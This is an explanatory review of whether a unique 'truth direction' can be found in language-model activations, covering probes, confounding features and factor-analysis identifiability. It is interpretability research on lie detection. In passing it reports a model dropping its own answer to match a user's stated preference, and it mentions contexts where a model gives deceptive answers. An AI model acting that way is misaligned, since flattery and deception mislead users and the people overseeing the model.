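# Can a unique truth direction be identified among correlated features in language models?

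## What a truth direction is and what it would mean to identify one

A truth direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers have reported such directions in many models since 2022, usually after training a simple classifier on labelled sentences. A reliable truth direction could reveal when a model's output contradicts information represented inside the model. However, true sentences also tend to be ones to which the model assigns high probability and that people endorse, so a direction may separate true from false sentences by tracking one of these other properties. Whether one direction can be called *the* truth direction therefore depends partly on whether the data can distinguish truth from the properties that correlate with it, which statisticians call a question of identification.

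### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation usually comes from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. Researchers mostly use the activation at the last token, here the full stop, because it can depend on the whole sentence. Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "The" cannot depend on "France". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so at any one layer the Paris sentence is represented by a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

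A direction in activation space is a vector whose length doesn't matter, only the proportions among its numbers. One measures how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. A linear probe uses this sum to classify activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a typical probe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They subtract the average activation μ from each activation *h*, compute *w* · (*h* − μ), and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* until true sentences score near 1 and false ones near 0. They call *w* the truth direction for the layer that the activations come from.

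Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the order is reversed, so flipping the sign of *w* would give an almost perfect classifier. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on sentences like the Paris one had AUROCs close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

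Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe that separates claims people of a past era believed from claims that even they thought were false is almost at a right angle to the truth probe.

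### The first probes and the first objection

The search for a truth direction began with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which used no labels and looked for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. The resulting classifier answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for prompting the models and calibrating their answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on labelled sentences. It averaged 71 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the model, on topics left out of its training. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted a linear probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B (the heads are the components that move information between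 tokens), and the best probe reached 83.3 percent on a benchmark of common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that linear probes trained on one kind of simple statement often work on another. Two other papers from 2023 questioned whether such methods detect truth or something correlated with it. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a larger model. It labelled 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly but only 37 to 41 percent of negated ones, which is worse than chance. They concluded that it had probably learned some other feature that matches truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random to film reviews,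 and label-free methods detected Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. By the time of *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), such confounding was the common theme of the criticism.

The more serious candidates for the confounding feature are properties that a model has to infer from the text, rather than the wording itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's sentences, with no access to activations, and accuracy stayed close to chance on most of the datasets.

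### Truth, probability, agreement and sentiment

Truth here means factual correctness, the narrow sense that Marks and Tegmark adopt. Probability is how likely the text is under a model, calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in turn. Agreement means that the speaker or the user endorses the statement. It depends on the setting as well as the statement, since one person may assert a sentence that another rejects. Sentiment is how positive the text sounds.

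Any two of the four can come apart:

| Pair | A sentence where they part | Why they usually go together |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and probability | "The city of Paris is not in Italy" is true but an unusual thing to write. | Most writing states a simple fact correctly more often than incorrectly. |
| Truth and agreement | "I am quite sure that Paris is in Italy" endorses a falsehood. | People mostly assert what they believe, and on simple facts they are mostly right. |
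| Truth and sentiment | "Everyone aboard the Titanic survived" is cheerful and false. | Words of approval, such as "right", double as words for correctness. |
| Probability and agreement | "Yes, Kevin Durant is a basketeer" endorses a claim in very rare wording. | Once a speaker has endorsed a claim, further text in line with it becomes likelier. |
| Probability and sentiment | "We regret to inform you that your application was unsuccessful" is predictable and unwelcome. | Advertising and polite letters run on stock praise. |
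| Agreement and sentiment | "I agree, the food was awful" endorses a complaint. | People tend to agree in warm words and disagree in cool ones. |

A language model can give a false sentence a much higher probability than a true one. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, gives "The Earth is flat" roughly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". Part of the difference comes from length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, and part comes from how often people quote the flat-earth slogan. A misspelled name reduces the probability of "Kevin Duarnt is basketball player" to about 10⁻²¹, although readers can still see that the sentence is true. Truth and probability can even be inversely related in negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark note that LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of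 any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

Separating agreement from truth takes a more elaborate setup. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used conversations in which the user claims expertise and states a preferred answer, and kept the cases where the model dropped its own earlier answer to match. Of these features, sentiment is probably the least correlated with truth in ordinary prose, but the two are strongly correlated in some datasets. For example, Burns and colleagues included film and product reviews with "Positive" and "Negative" as the candidate answers, so the correct answer is the sentiment of the review.

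A language model is trained only to predict the next token, but it may still encode truth because truth helps predict what comes next. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a text claiming that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to call this an old misconception next, whereas a text with the correct claim will move on to other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data with a related pattern, in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later came to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions. But tone and endorsement also help predict what comes next, so there is as much reason to expect the model to have directions for them, correlated with the one for truth.

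### What identification means

A quantity is identified when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one value it could have. It is not identified when two different values would produce exactly the same data. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not fix a failure of identification. Suppose that in some collection of text the speaker endorses every true sentence and rejects every false one. A probe for truth and a probe for the speaker's agreement would then learn from the same labels, and a million more sentences of the same kind would not separate the two. Adding false claims that the speaker sincerely asserts would start to separate them.

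*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines such a correlation between the correct answer and the model's own output. If the model answers correctly throughout the probe's training data, the two always match, and the probe may track either one. The two differ once the data includes contexts in which the model gives deceptive answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that experimenters can separate truth from every feature that correlates with it. Their examples of such features include "true and commonly believed", "true and verifiable", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that researchers can rule out some of these by choosing better sentences, but never all, because a sentence needs an undisputed label to enter the training set, and people can verify and already believe most undisputed sentences. The argument is strong for common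 belief and verifiability, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their own data cannot separate truth from either. It is much weaker for probability and negation, which experimenters can vary at will while keeping the labels certain.

Data may determine a plane in activation space but not which line in that plane represents truth, so a claim that the truth direction is unique could mean several things.

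### Four senses of "unique"

1. Is there a unique truth subspace?
2. Is there a unique truth axis within the subspace?
3. Is there a unique readout vector, the set of weights that best recovers truth from an activation?
4. Is there one direction that the model itself uses?

The truth subspace is the set of directions along which average activations differ between true and false statements in at least one kind of text. If the averages for city sentences, Spanish vocabulary and arithmetic all differ in the same direction, the subspace is a line. Otherwise it is a plane or larger. This is the most tractable of the four because anyone with labelled text can measure the averages, but the result depends on the texts included and on the layer. Poulis and colleagues compared two directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one that reverses its sign when a sentence contains "not" and one that keeps it. At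 layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the constant one for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounts for about 0.33, and by the middle layers the constant direction dominates.

Knowing which subspace contains the truth direction is not enough to identify the direction. If activations move along one direction when truth changes and along another when probability changes, the two directions span a plane. Someone else could describe the same plane with a "plausible truth" axis halfway between them and a "surprising truth" axis at right angles to it. Both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly. Factor analysis, the branch of statistics that explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities, has the same ambiguity, and choosing among the descriptions requires labels or further assumptions.

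The best weights for detecting a feature, its readout vector, generally differ from its loading vector, the direction in which the feature moves activations. For example, let truth *t* and sentiment *s* each be +1 or −1, independently, and let the activation be *t*(1, 0) + *s*(1, 1). The loading vector of truth is (1, 0), but reading along it gives *t* + *s*, a mixture of truth and sentiment. The weights (1, −1) cancel sentiment and return exactly *t*, and they lie at 45 degrees to the loading vector. Marks and Tegmark criticise logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, because it tilts away from interfering features and so can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. They prefer the difference in means, which is the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones. In the example, this recovers the direction (1, 0) only because sentiment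 is balanced across true and false sentences. If true sentences were more positive in sentiment, the difference in means would tilt towards (1, 1).

The same example weakens a well-known piece of evidence that truth lies in a subspace and not only along a single direction. Li and colleagues inferred this after they trained a second probe at a right angle to their first and found that it still beat chance. In the example, the direction at a right angle to (1, −1) is (1, 1). Projecting onto (1, 1) gives *t* + 2*s*, which has an AUROC of 0.75 even though truth has only one loading vector.

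The readout vectors of two probes can also have a low cosine similarity even though the probes rank sentences almost identically. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 100, so a probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores. When Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by how much the test activations vary in each direction, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

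Reading truth accurately from a direction can't settle whether the model uses it, which is a causal question. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast perfectly by reversing the uncle's tips, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle trades on his own predictions. Following the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann require that a representation of truth carry information about truth, that the model use it in its task, and that it be capable of being wrong. Researchers can test for use by changing activations along a direction and observing the output. Ying and colleagues define truth directions only by the information they carry. When they intervened, pushing activations along the direction that carries truth information across all their domains made the model's answers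 slightly worse, while pushing along domain-specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers.

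## What activations alone leave undetermined

A researcher can record thousands of activations for each sentence and would like to explain them by a few quantities, such as truth, probability, agreement and sentiment. Factor analysis began in psychology as a way to solve the same kind of problem, inferring a few hidden abilities from many test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman used it to argue that a single general intelligence lay behind pupils' marks in different subjects. Without labels, the researcher can at best find the subspace that contains the directions for truth and the other quantities, but can't tell which direction belongs to truth.

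### The factor model

The factor model treats an activation *h*, a list of *d* numbers, as a weighted sum of *m* factors plus noise:

*h* = μ + Λ*f* + ε

Here μ is the average activation and *f* lists the values of the *m* factors for one sentence. The matrix Λ is *d* × *m*, and each column is the loading vector of one factor. If truth goes up by one unit and the other factors stay fixed, the activation changes by the truth column of Λ. The noise ε is the part of the activation that the factors do not account for.

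Without labels nobody observes *f*. What one can measure is how the *d* numbers vary together, which statisticians record in a covariance matrix Σ. If the noise is uncorrelated with the factors, the model implies

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ is the covariance matrix of the factors and Ψ that of the noise. When every factor has variance 1, the off-diagonal entries of Φ are correlations, such as the correlation between truth and probability across the texts.

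### Separating noise from shared variation

In *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, Anderson and Rubin (1956) first ask whether Σ splits in only one way into a shared part ΛΦΛᵀ and noise Ψ, and then whether the shared part has only one possible set of axes. They assume that noise is uncorrelated across dimensions, so it affects only the variances on the diagonal of Σ, and all covariance between dimensions comes from the factors.

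An example from *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) shows how an item's variance splits between a single factor and noise. Four test items, each with variance 1, have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on one ability. The covariance of two items is the product of their loadings, so the covariances among the first three items are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The ability's share of the first item's variance is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the item's loading must be 0.8 and the other 0.36 of its variance is noise. Two items would not be enough, since a covariance of 0.48 fits loadings of 0.96 and 0.5 as well as 0.8 and 0.6.

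Anderson and Rubin prove that the split for *m* factors is unique if deleting any single dimension still leaves two separate sets of *m* dimensions, in each of which the loading vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others). This requires at least 2*m* + 1 dimensions, or nine for four factors, and activations have thousands.

The assumption of uncorrelated noise is a bigger worry. The residual stream carries information about grammar, topic, names and much else, which makes many dimensions vary together. Four factors could not account for all this shared variation, so a realistic model would need many more factors or correlated noise. Correlated noise can be hard to distinguish from another factor.

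If the split succeeds, the data identify ΛΦΛᵀ and therefore the *m*-dimensional subspace that the loading vectors span, which Anderson and Rubin call the factor space. With one factor, this subspace is a line, so the direction is unique apart from its sign. If truth were the only thing that made activations vary together, unlabelled text would be enough to find its direction. With two or more factors, activations alone don't determine which direction in the subspace corresponds to truth.

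### Rotation freedom

Take any invertible matrix *T* with *m* rows and *m* columns, and define new loadings and new factors:

Λ\* = Λ*T* and *f*\* = *T*⁻¹*f*

Then Λ\**f*\* = Λ*TT*⁻¹*f* = Λ*f*, so the new description reproduces every activation exactly. The new factors have covariance Φ\* = *T*⁻¹Φ(*T*⁻¹)ᵀ, and Λ\*Φ\*Λ\*ᵀ equals ΛΦΛᵀ. Each new factor is a mixture of the old ones, such as truth plus half of sentiment. Statisticians call this rotation, although *T* may also stretch and skew the axes. Measuring more than covariances isn't enough to choose between the two descriptions, because they agree on every activation. We also have to restrict the factors, for instance by requiring them to be independent.

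With four factors, *T* has 16 free numbers. Some of this freedom is harmless, because doubling a factor's values and halving its loading vector changes nothing of interest. Setting every factor's variance to 1 leaves 12 free numbers. For *m* factors, *m*² − *m* remain, and *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) gives this as the minimum number of further restrictions needed for unique loadings. If the four factors must also be uncorrelated, six more conditions apply and six free numbers remain, one rotation angle for each pair of factors.

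| Number of factors | Free numbers in *T* | With unit variances | With uncorrelated factors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 45 |

Even when the count reaches zero, the signs and the order of the factors remain arbitrary.

The drop from 12 to 6 rules out no candidate for the truth direction. Even when the factors have to be uncorrelated, one can choose *T* to point the first loading vector in any direction in the factor space. The assumption that factors are uncorrelated only restricts how the axes combine. It is also false of the factors that matter here, since true sentences tend to be more probable.

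The covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional activation has 8,390,656 distinct entries, far more than the 20,480 numbers needed to describe four uncorrelated factors and their noise. The extra entries can show that a four-factor model fits badly, but they do not constrain *T*, so the freedom in *T* does not come from a shortage of measurements.

### A worked example

Suppose activations lie in a plane without noise, where truth has loading vector (1, 0) and probability has loading vector (0, 1). Suppose also that the two factors each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.8. Then each coordinate of the activation has variance 1, and the covariance between the two coordinates is 0.8.

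Suppose instead there are two uncorrelated factors, with loading vectors (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6). The first coordinate has variance 1² + 0² = 1, and the second has variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Their covariance is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The covariance matrix is the same as before, but the axis one would label "truth" has turned by about 39 degrees.

The uncorrelated factors are truth and the part of probability that truth does not predict, rescaled to variance 1. Truth therefore has the same value for every sentence in both descriptions. Its loading vector differs because a loading vector describes how the activation changes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, and the two descriptions fix different factors. If probability stays fixed, a change in truth moves the activation along (1, 0). If only the part of probability that truth does not predict stays fixed, probability rises with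 truth, and the activation moves along (1, 0.8). Neither description is a mistake. The difference in means, which tilts towards correlated factors, would also point along (1, 0.8).

Other pairs of factors fit equally well:

| Factors | Loading vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth; probability | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Truth; the part of probability that truth does not predict | (1, 0.8); (0, 0.6) | 0 |
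| Truth and probability together; the contrast between them | (0.95, 0.95); (0.32, −0.32) | 0 |
| Probability; the part of truth that probability does not predict | (0.8, 1); (0.6, 0) | 0 |

Statisticians often choose among such descriptions by convention. One convention that Anderson and Rubin list requires the loadings to have zeros in a triangular pattern. This gives (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), or (0.8, 1) and (0.6, 0) if the two coordinates are numbered in the opposite order. Another requires the loading vectors to be at right angles, which gives (0.95, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.32). Anderson and Rubin call such conventions "more or less arbitrary" because no psychological theory supports them.

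Principal component analysis, a related method that finds the directions of greatest variance, does not solve the problem. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) notes, its axes are unique up to sign, but that is because they are chosen to maximize variance, and a truth direction need not do so. In the example, the direction of greatest variance is (1, 1), halfway between truth and probability.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers fit factor models to real activations. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted them to residual-stream activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million for each fit. They divided activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and gave each region its own ten factors, because some concepts do not follow one straight direction through the whole space. They treat the subspace in each region as meaningful and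 the choice of axes within it as a convention. Even so, when they asked GPT-5-mini and human annotators whether individual axes captured differences in meaning or in syntax, both rarely answered "no pattern". The axes started from random values and the quality of the fit does not depend on their orientation, so many other axes in the same subspace would probably have looked just as meaningful. The fact that people can interpret a truth axis is therefore weak evidence for it.

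### Loading vectors and readout vectors

A probe gives a readout vector. Once the truth value of every sentence is fixed, the readout does not depend on how one defines the other factors, but the loading vector still does. In the plane above, the first coordinate of the activation equals truth, so the readout (1, 0) recovers truth whether the second factor is probability or only the part of probability that truth does not predict. The loading vector differs by 39 degrees between these two definitions.

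When activations have more dimensions than factors, the readout is no longer unique either. Ignoring noise, a readout *w* recovers truth exactly if its dot product with truth's loading vector is 1 and its dot product with every other loading vector is 0. These conditions give *m* equations, one per factor, for *d* unknown weights, so the solutions form a family of *d* − *m* dimensions. With four factors in a 4,096-dimensional activation, the family has 4,092 dimensions.

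Even in three dimensions, two readouts at right angles can both recover truth perfectly. Suppose truth has loading vector (1, 0, 1) and sentiment has (0, 1, 1), so that the activation contains truth, sentiment and their sum. Truth can be read directly from the first number, with weights (1, 0, 0), or by subtracting the second number from the third, with weights (0, −1, 1).

When activations are noisy, one linear readout of truth usually has the smallest average squared error. Its weights are Σ⁻¹*c*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and *c* lists the covariance of truth with each activation dimension. These weights depend on the noise as well as on how each feature moves the activations. If the dimension that holds sentiment becomes noisier in a new kind of text, the best weights shift away from it, even though truth still moves activations in the same direction. A low cosine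 similarity between probes trained on two datasets is therefore poor evidence that a model represents truth in two different ways.

A feature's loading vector and its readout can also be almost perpendicular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the claim that features combine linearly in an activation from the claim that a linear probe can recover them, which researchers often treat as the same claim. In their introductory example, with the features "cat" and "happy", each feature's probe is perpendicular to the other feature's loading vector, as in the examples with truth and sentiment.

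Their more extreme construction uses a unit vector *c* for each feature and two unit vectors, *a* and *b*, that all features share. All of these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each feature has the loading vector *c* + 3*a* and the readout *c* + 3*b*. The dot product of a feature's readout with its own loading vector is about 1, and with any other feature's loading vector it is about 0, so the probes work. But a feature's loading vector and readout are about 84 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.1), while the loading vectors of any two features are only about 26 degrees apart.

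The construction needs enough dimensions and only a few active features at a time, because the small leftover overlaps add up. It also needs long vectors, here about 3.2 times the length of *c*. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the probes are accurate, each feature's loading vector and readout must nearly coincide. Their proofs show what linear representations allow, but they did not measure how far apart the two vectors are in a trained model. They also apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Such a network has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back, and researchers have disagreed about which gives the feature's true direction. On this account, the two sets of weights have different roles, and neither is the true direction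 on its own.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings, and they often convert readouts into loadings with a method by Haufe and colleagues. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the version for a single classifier, which multiplies its weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the plane above, this turns the readout (1, 0) into (1, 0.8). *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a fuller version, which also multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the readouts' outputs. Applying this version jointly to the readouts for truth and probability gives truth the loading vector (1, 0). The result for truth therefore depends on which other quantities one reads out at the same time.

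### Factor scores

Knowing Λ, Φ and Ψ exactly is usually not enough to work out the factor values for a given sentence, because *d* measurements would have to determine *m* factor values and *d* noise values. Psychologists call this factor score indeterminacy. In Johnson's example with four test items, the best linear estimate of the ability captures about 74 percent of its variance. The other 26 percent can come from any variable uncorrelated with the items, so infinitely many versions of "the ability" fit the same model. According to Peeters, if the data determine a share ρ² of a factor's variance, the correlation between two such versions can be as low as 2ρ² − 1. This minimum is about 0.48 in Johnson's example and zero when the share is one half.

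This problem shrinks as dimensions are added. Peeters proves that it vanishes in the limit if each factor keeps affecting a fixed fraction of the dimensions and its effects do not fade relative to the noise. Suppose that truth accounts for 1 percent of the variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, with independent noise. The data then determine almost 98 percent of the variance in truth, and any two versions of truth that fit the data correlate at 0.95 or more. With 100 such dimensions, the data would determine only about half. Noise in real activations is correlated, so they determine truth less well than this, but little indeterminacy of this kind can remain where a probe separates true from false sentences almost perfectly. Adding dimensions does not remove the rotation problem, however, because Peeters's result applies only once other restrictions have fixed the axes. Without those restrictions,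 the factors can be recovered only up to a rotation.

### What next-token prediction adds

The argument so far has ignored that a language model uses its activations to predict text. Those predictions don't uniquely determine the activations, because two models can make identical predictions from different activations. For each text *x*, a model computes a final activation *r*(*x*). It takes the dot product of *r*(*x*) with an output vector *u*(*y*) for each possible next token *y*, and these products determine the probabilities. If we multiply every *r*(*x*) by an invertible matrix *M* and every *u*(*y*) by the transpose of *M*⁻¹, all the products stay the same.

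*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier theorem to show that if two models have the same number of dimensions and give the same next-token probabilities for every text, their final activations can differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem needs a diversity condition, which requires both the activations and the differences between output vectors to span the whole space. Without this condition, the linear relation holds only on the part of the space that affects the predictions, and the models may differ in nonlinear ways elsewhere.

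Two models can make the same predictions even if their final activations differ by an invertible linear map. If a probe can read truth from one model's activations, a suitably transformed probe gives exactly the same scores on the other's. But a linear map can change angles, so a model's predictions do not determine whether its directions for truth and sentiment are at right angles. More generally, identifiability always holds up to some class of transformations, and narrowing that class usually requires stronger assumptions (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025). Directions chosen for their effect on a model's output are not unique either, according to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026).

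The theorem is about an ideal case. Marconato and colleagues point out that trained models may not have the capacity to match the distribution of real text exactly, and that they give some probability to every sequence, including those that never occur. The theorem also covers only the final activation, whereas researchers usually look for truth in earlier layers.

In practice, models may differ in more limited ways than a general linear map allows. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers with 64-dimensional activations, trained from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations failed on the others, but it explained 97.6 to 99.0 percent of their variance after a single rotation of each model's activations at a given point in the network. These rotations were nearly as far from the identity as random rotations. Rotations preserve angles,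 so these models share more geometry than the theorem guarantees, although their identical token embeddings may have helped.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect activations to hidden concepts directly. They suppose that a set of discrete concepts, which may depend on one another in any way, generates both a text and its next token. They then prove that the final activation of an ideally trained model is approximately

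*r*(*x*) ≈ *A* · [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*

The bracket lists the log probability of every combination *c* of concept values, given the text. With four yes-or-no concepts, it has 16 entries. *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. Besides diversity, the approximation requires that the text and next token almost determine the concepts, and that swapping one next token for another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. If these conditions hold, the theorem explains why linear probes work. It shows that a concept like truth can have a direction, but it does not identify that direction because it does not supply *A*.

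Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory using word pairs for 27 concepts, where the words in each pair differ in only one concept, such as gender. For each concept, they computed the average difference in activations and trained a linear classifier. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier's weights aligned mainly with the difference for its own concept, as the theory predicts. But pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to make for truth. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Italy", for example, makes the sentence less probable as well as false.

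The theorem also does not determine which concepts to count. Suppose that text depends on whether a claim is true and whether the speaker endorses it. We can also describe the same four combinations by whether the claim is true and whether the speaker judges it correctly, by endorsing a true claim or rejecting a false one. Both descriptions fit the same text equally well, and the theorem applies to both. But changing truth while keeping endorsement fixed generally moves the activation in a different direction from changing truth while keeping the correctness of the judgment fixed, because the second change also requires changing endorsement.

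## Assumptions that would fix the axes

With four factors of variance 1, unlabelled activations leave 12 numbers undetermined, which further assumptions must fix. The common assumption that the factors are independent is false for truth, probability, agreement and sentiment. Most alternatives allow correlated factors, but they require texts in which truth changes while the other factors stay fixed, or datasets selected only for truth. Ordinary writing contains few of either.

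### Known zero loadings

Psychologists sometimes know that a test does not depend on a certain ability. A page of sums hardly tests vocabulary, for example, so one can set its loading on vocabulary to zero. Building on a 1955 report by W. G. Howe, the statistician Karl Jöreskog proposed in 1969 that enough zeros of this kind would fix the axes. J. E. Dunn showed that the proposed conditions were insufficient, and Jöreskog revised them. Peeters (2019), in *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric*, proves that the revised conditions work for correlated factors except that they leave the signs open, and adds a condition to fix the signs. For *m* factors, the full set is:

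1. Each factor has at least *m* − 1 dimensions in which its loading is known to be zero.
2. In those dimensions, the loadings of the other *m* − 1 factors are linearly independent.
3. Each factor has variance 1.
4. Each factor has one non-zero loading whose sign is known.

Four factors need three zeros each, or 12 in all, which matches the 12 free numbers. In the simplest arrangement, four of the dimensions each respond to only one factor, a different one for each dimension. Suppose we form a new loading vector for truth by adding multiples of the other three loading vectors to the original. The new vector must still be zero in the dimension that responds only to probability. Only probability's loading vector has a non-zero entry there, so its multiple must be zero. The same reasoning excludes agreement and sentiment, which leaves only the original vector, up to its length and sign. The argument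 doesn't use the correlations among the factors, so it works however closely truth and probability are correlated.

The second condition matters when the dimensions respond to several factors. Suppose that probability's loadings are exactly twice agreement's in all three dimensions that truth does not affect. Subtracting twice agreement's loading vector from probability's then gives a vector that is zero in those dimensions, and adding any multiple of it to truth's vector keeps the zeros there.

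The three zeros in truth's loading vector fix that vector, but they don't fix truth's value for each sentence. One dimension that responds to truth and to none of the other three factors is enough to fix those values, because it measures truth directly, apart from noise. A human label for truth is also enough.

A set of exactly 12 zeros also can't be tested because, as Peeters points out, a minimal set of restrictions amounts to a choice of rotation and fits the data as well as any other four-factor model. Data can contradict the zeros only if there are more than 12.

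### Matched pairs

Activation dimensions do not come with descriptions as psychological tests do. Nobody has a reason to expect that, say, the 1,207th number in the residual stream ignores sentiment. In practice, researchers have to get the zeros from the design of the texts instead. The usual design is a matched pair, two texts that differ in one factor. The difference between their activations is

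*h*₂ − *h*₁ = Λ(*f*₂ − *f*₁) + noise

If only truth differs within a pair, *f*₂ − *f*₁ is zero for probability, agreement and sentiment. Averaging the difference in activations over many such pairs gives a multiple of truth's loading vector, so these pairs are enough to find that vector's direction. Constructing a readout for truth also requires cancelling the other three loading vectors, which takes either pairs that change the other factors or some other information about those vectors. Four kinds of pair, one for each factor, again supply 12 zeros, this time in the factor changes rather than in Λ.

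This method still works in theory when the factors are correlated, but the pairs it needs are hard to find. The false version of a familiar sentence is usually less probable than the true one, and averaging over more pairs doesn't remove a difference they all share. Suppose that truth has loading vector (1, 0) and probability has (0, 1), as in the earlier example, and that probability rises by 0.3 whenever truth rises by 1. The pairs then give the direction (1, 0.3), which is about 17 degrees from truth's loading vector.

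Researchers can measure the probability the model gives each text and keep only pairs whose probabilities match. However, a model that gives two dates for a minor treaty the same probability may not encode which is correct, so its activations may contain no difference in truth to measure. A better design makes a known falsehood probable through its context, such as a quotation from someone who believes it. The context must be the same in both texts, or it may also change agreement. The design doesn't control for features that researchers didn't think to hold fixed, such as how widely people believe a claim.

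### Sparsity

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1935 that the axes could be fixed without knowing in advance which loadings are zero. His criterion, simple structure, is that each test should depend on only a few factors. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, is a widely used version for uncorrelated factors. It rotates the axes to maximise the variance of the squared loadings within each column, so that most loadings are either large or close to zero.

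*When it counts* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes, 2023) gives an example with six measurements and two factors, where one factor affects the first three measurements and the other affects the last three. If every non-zero loading is 1, the squared loadings in each column are three ones and three zeros, with a variance of 0.25. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes every squared loading 0.5, with a variance of zero, so varimax returns the original axes. One zero would be enough to fix the rotation here, and the example has six. Wrong axes would be unlikely to produce so many zeros by chance, which is the main reason to trust simple structure.

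Varimax cannot return truth and probability if they are correlated, because it considers only uncorrelated factors. Thurstone allowed correlated ones. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) describes a modern method that allows correlated factors. It first fits uncorrelated factors, then searches among skewed axes for the sparsest loadings. But simple structure is plausible only if the individual measurements are meaningful, as vocabulary and arithmetic tests are. Most of the individual numbers in a residual stream are not meaningful.

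Sparse autoencoders assume another kind of sparsity, in which few features are active in any one text but each feature can affect any number of dimensions. Classical theorems guarantee that such a method recovers the right features if their loading vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this condition holds in language models, where concepts like truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated.

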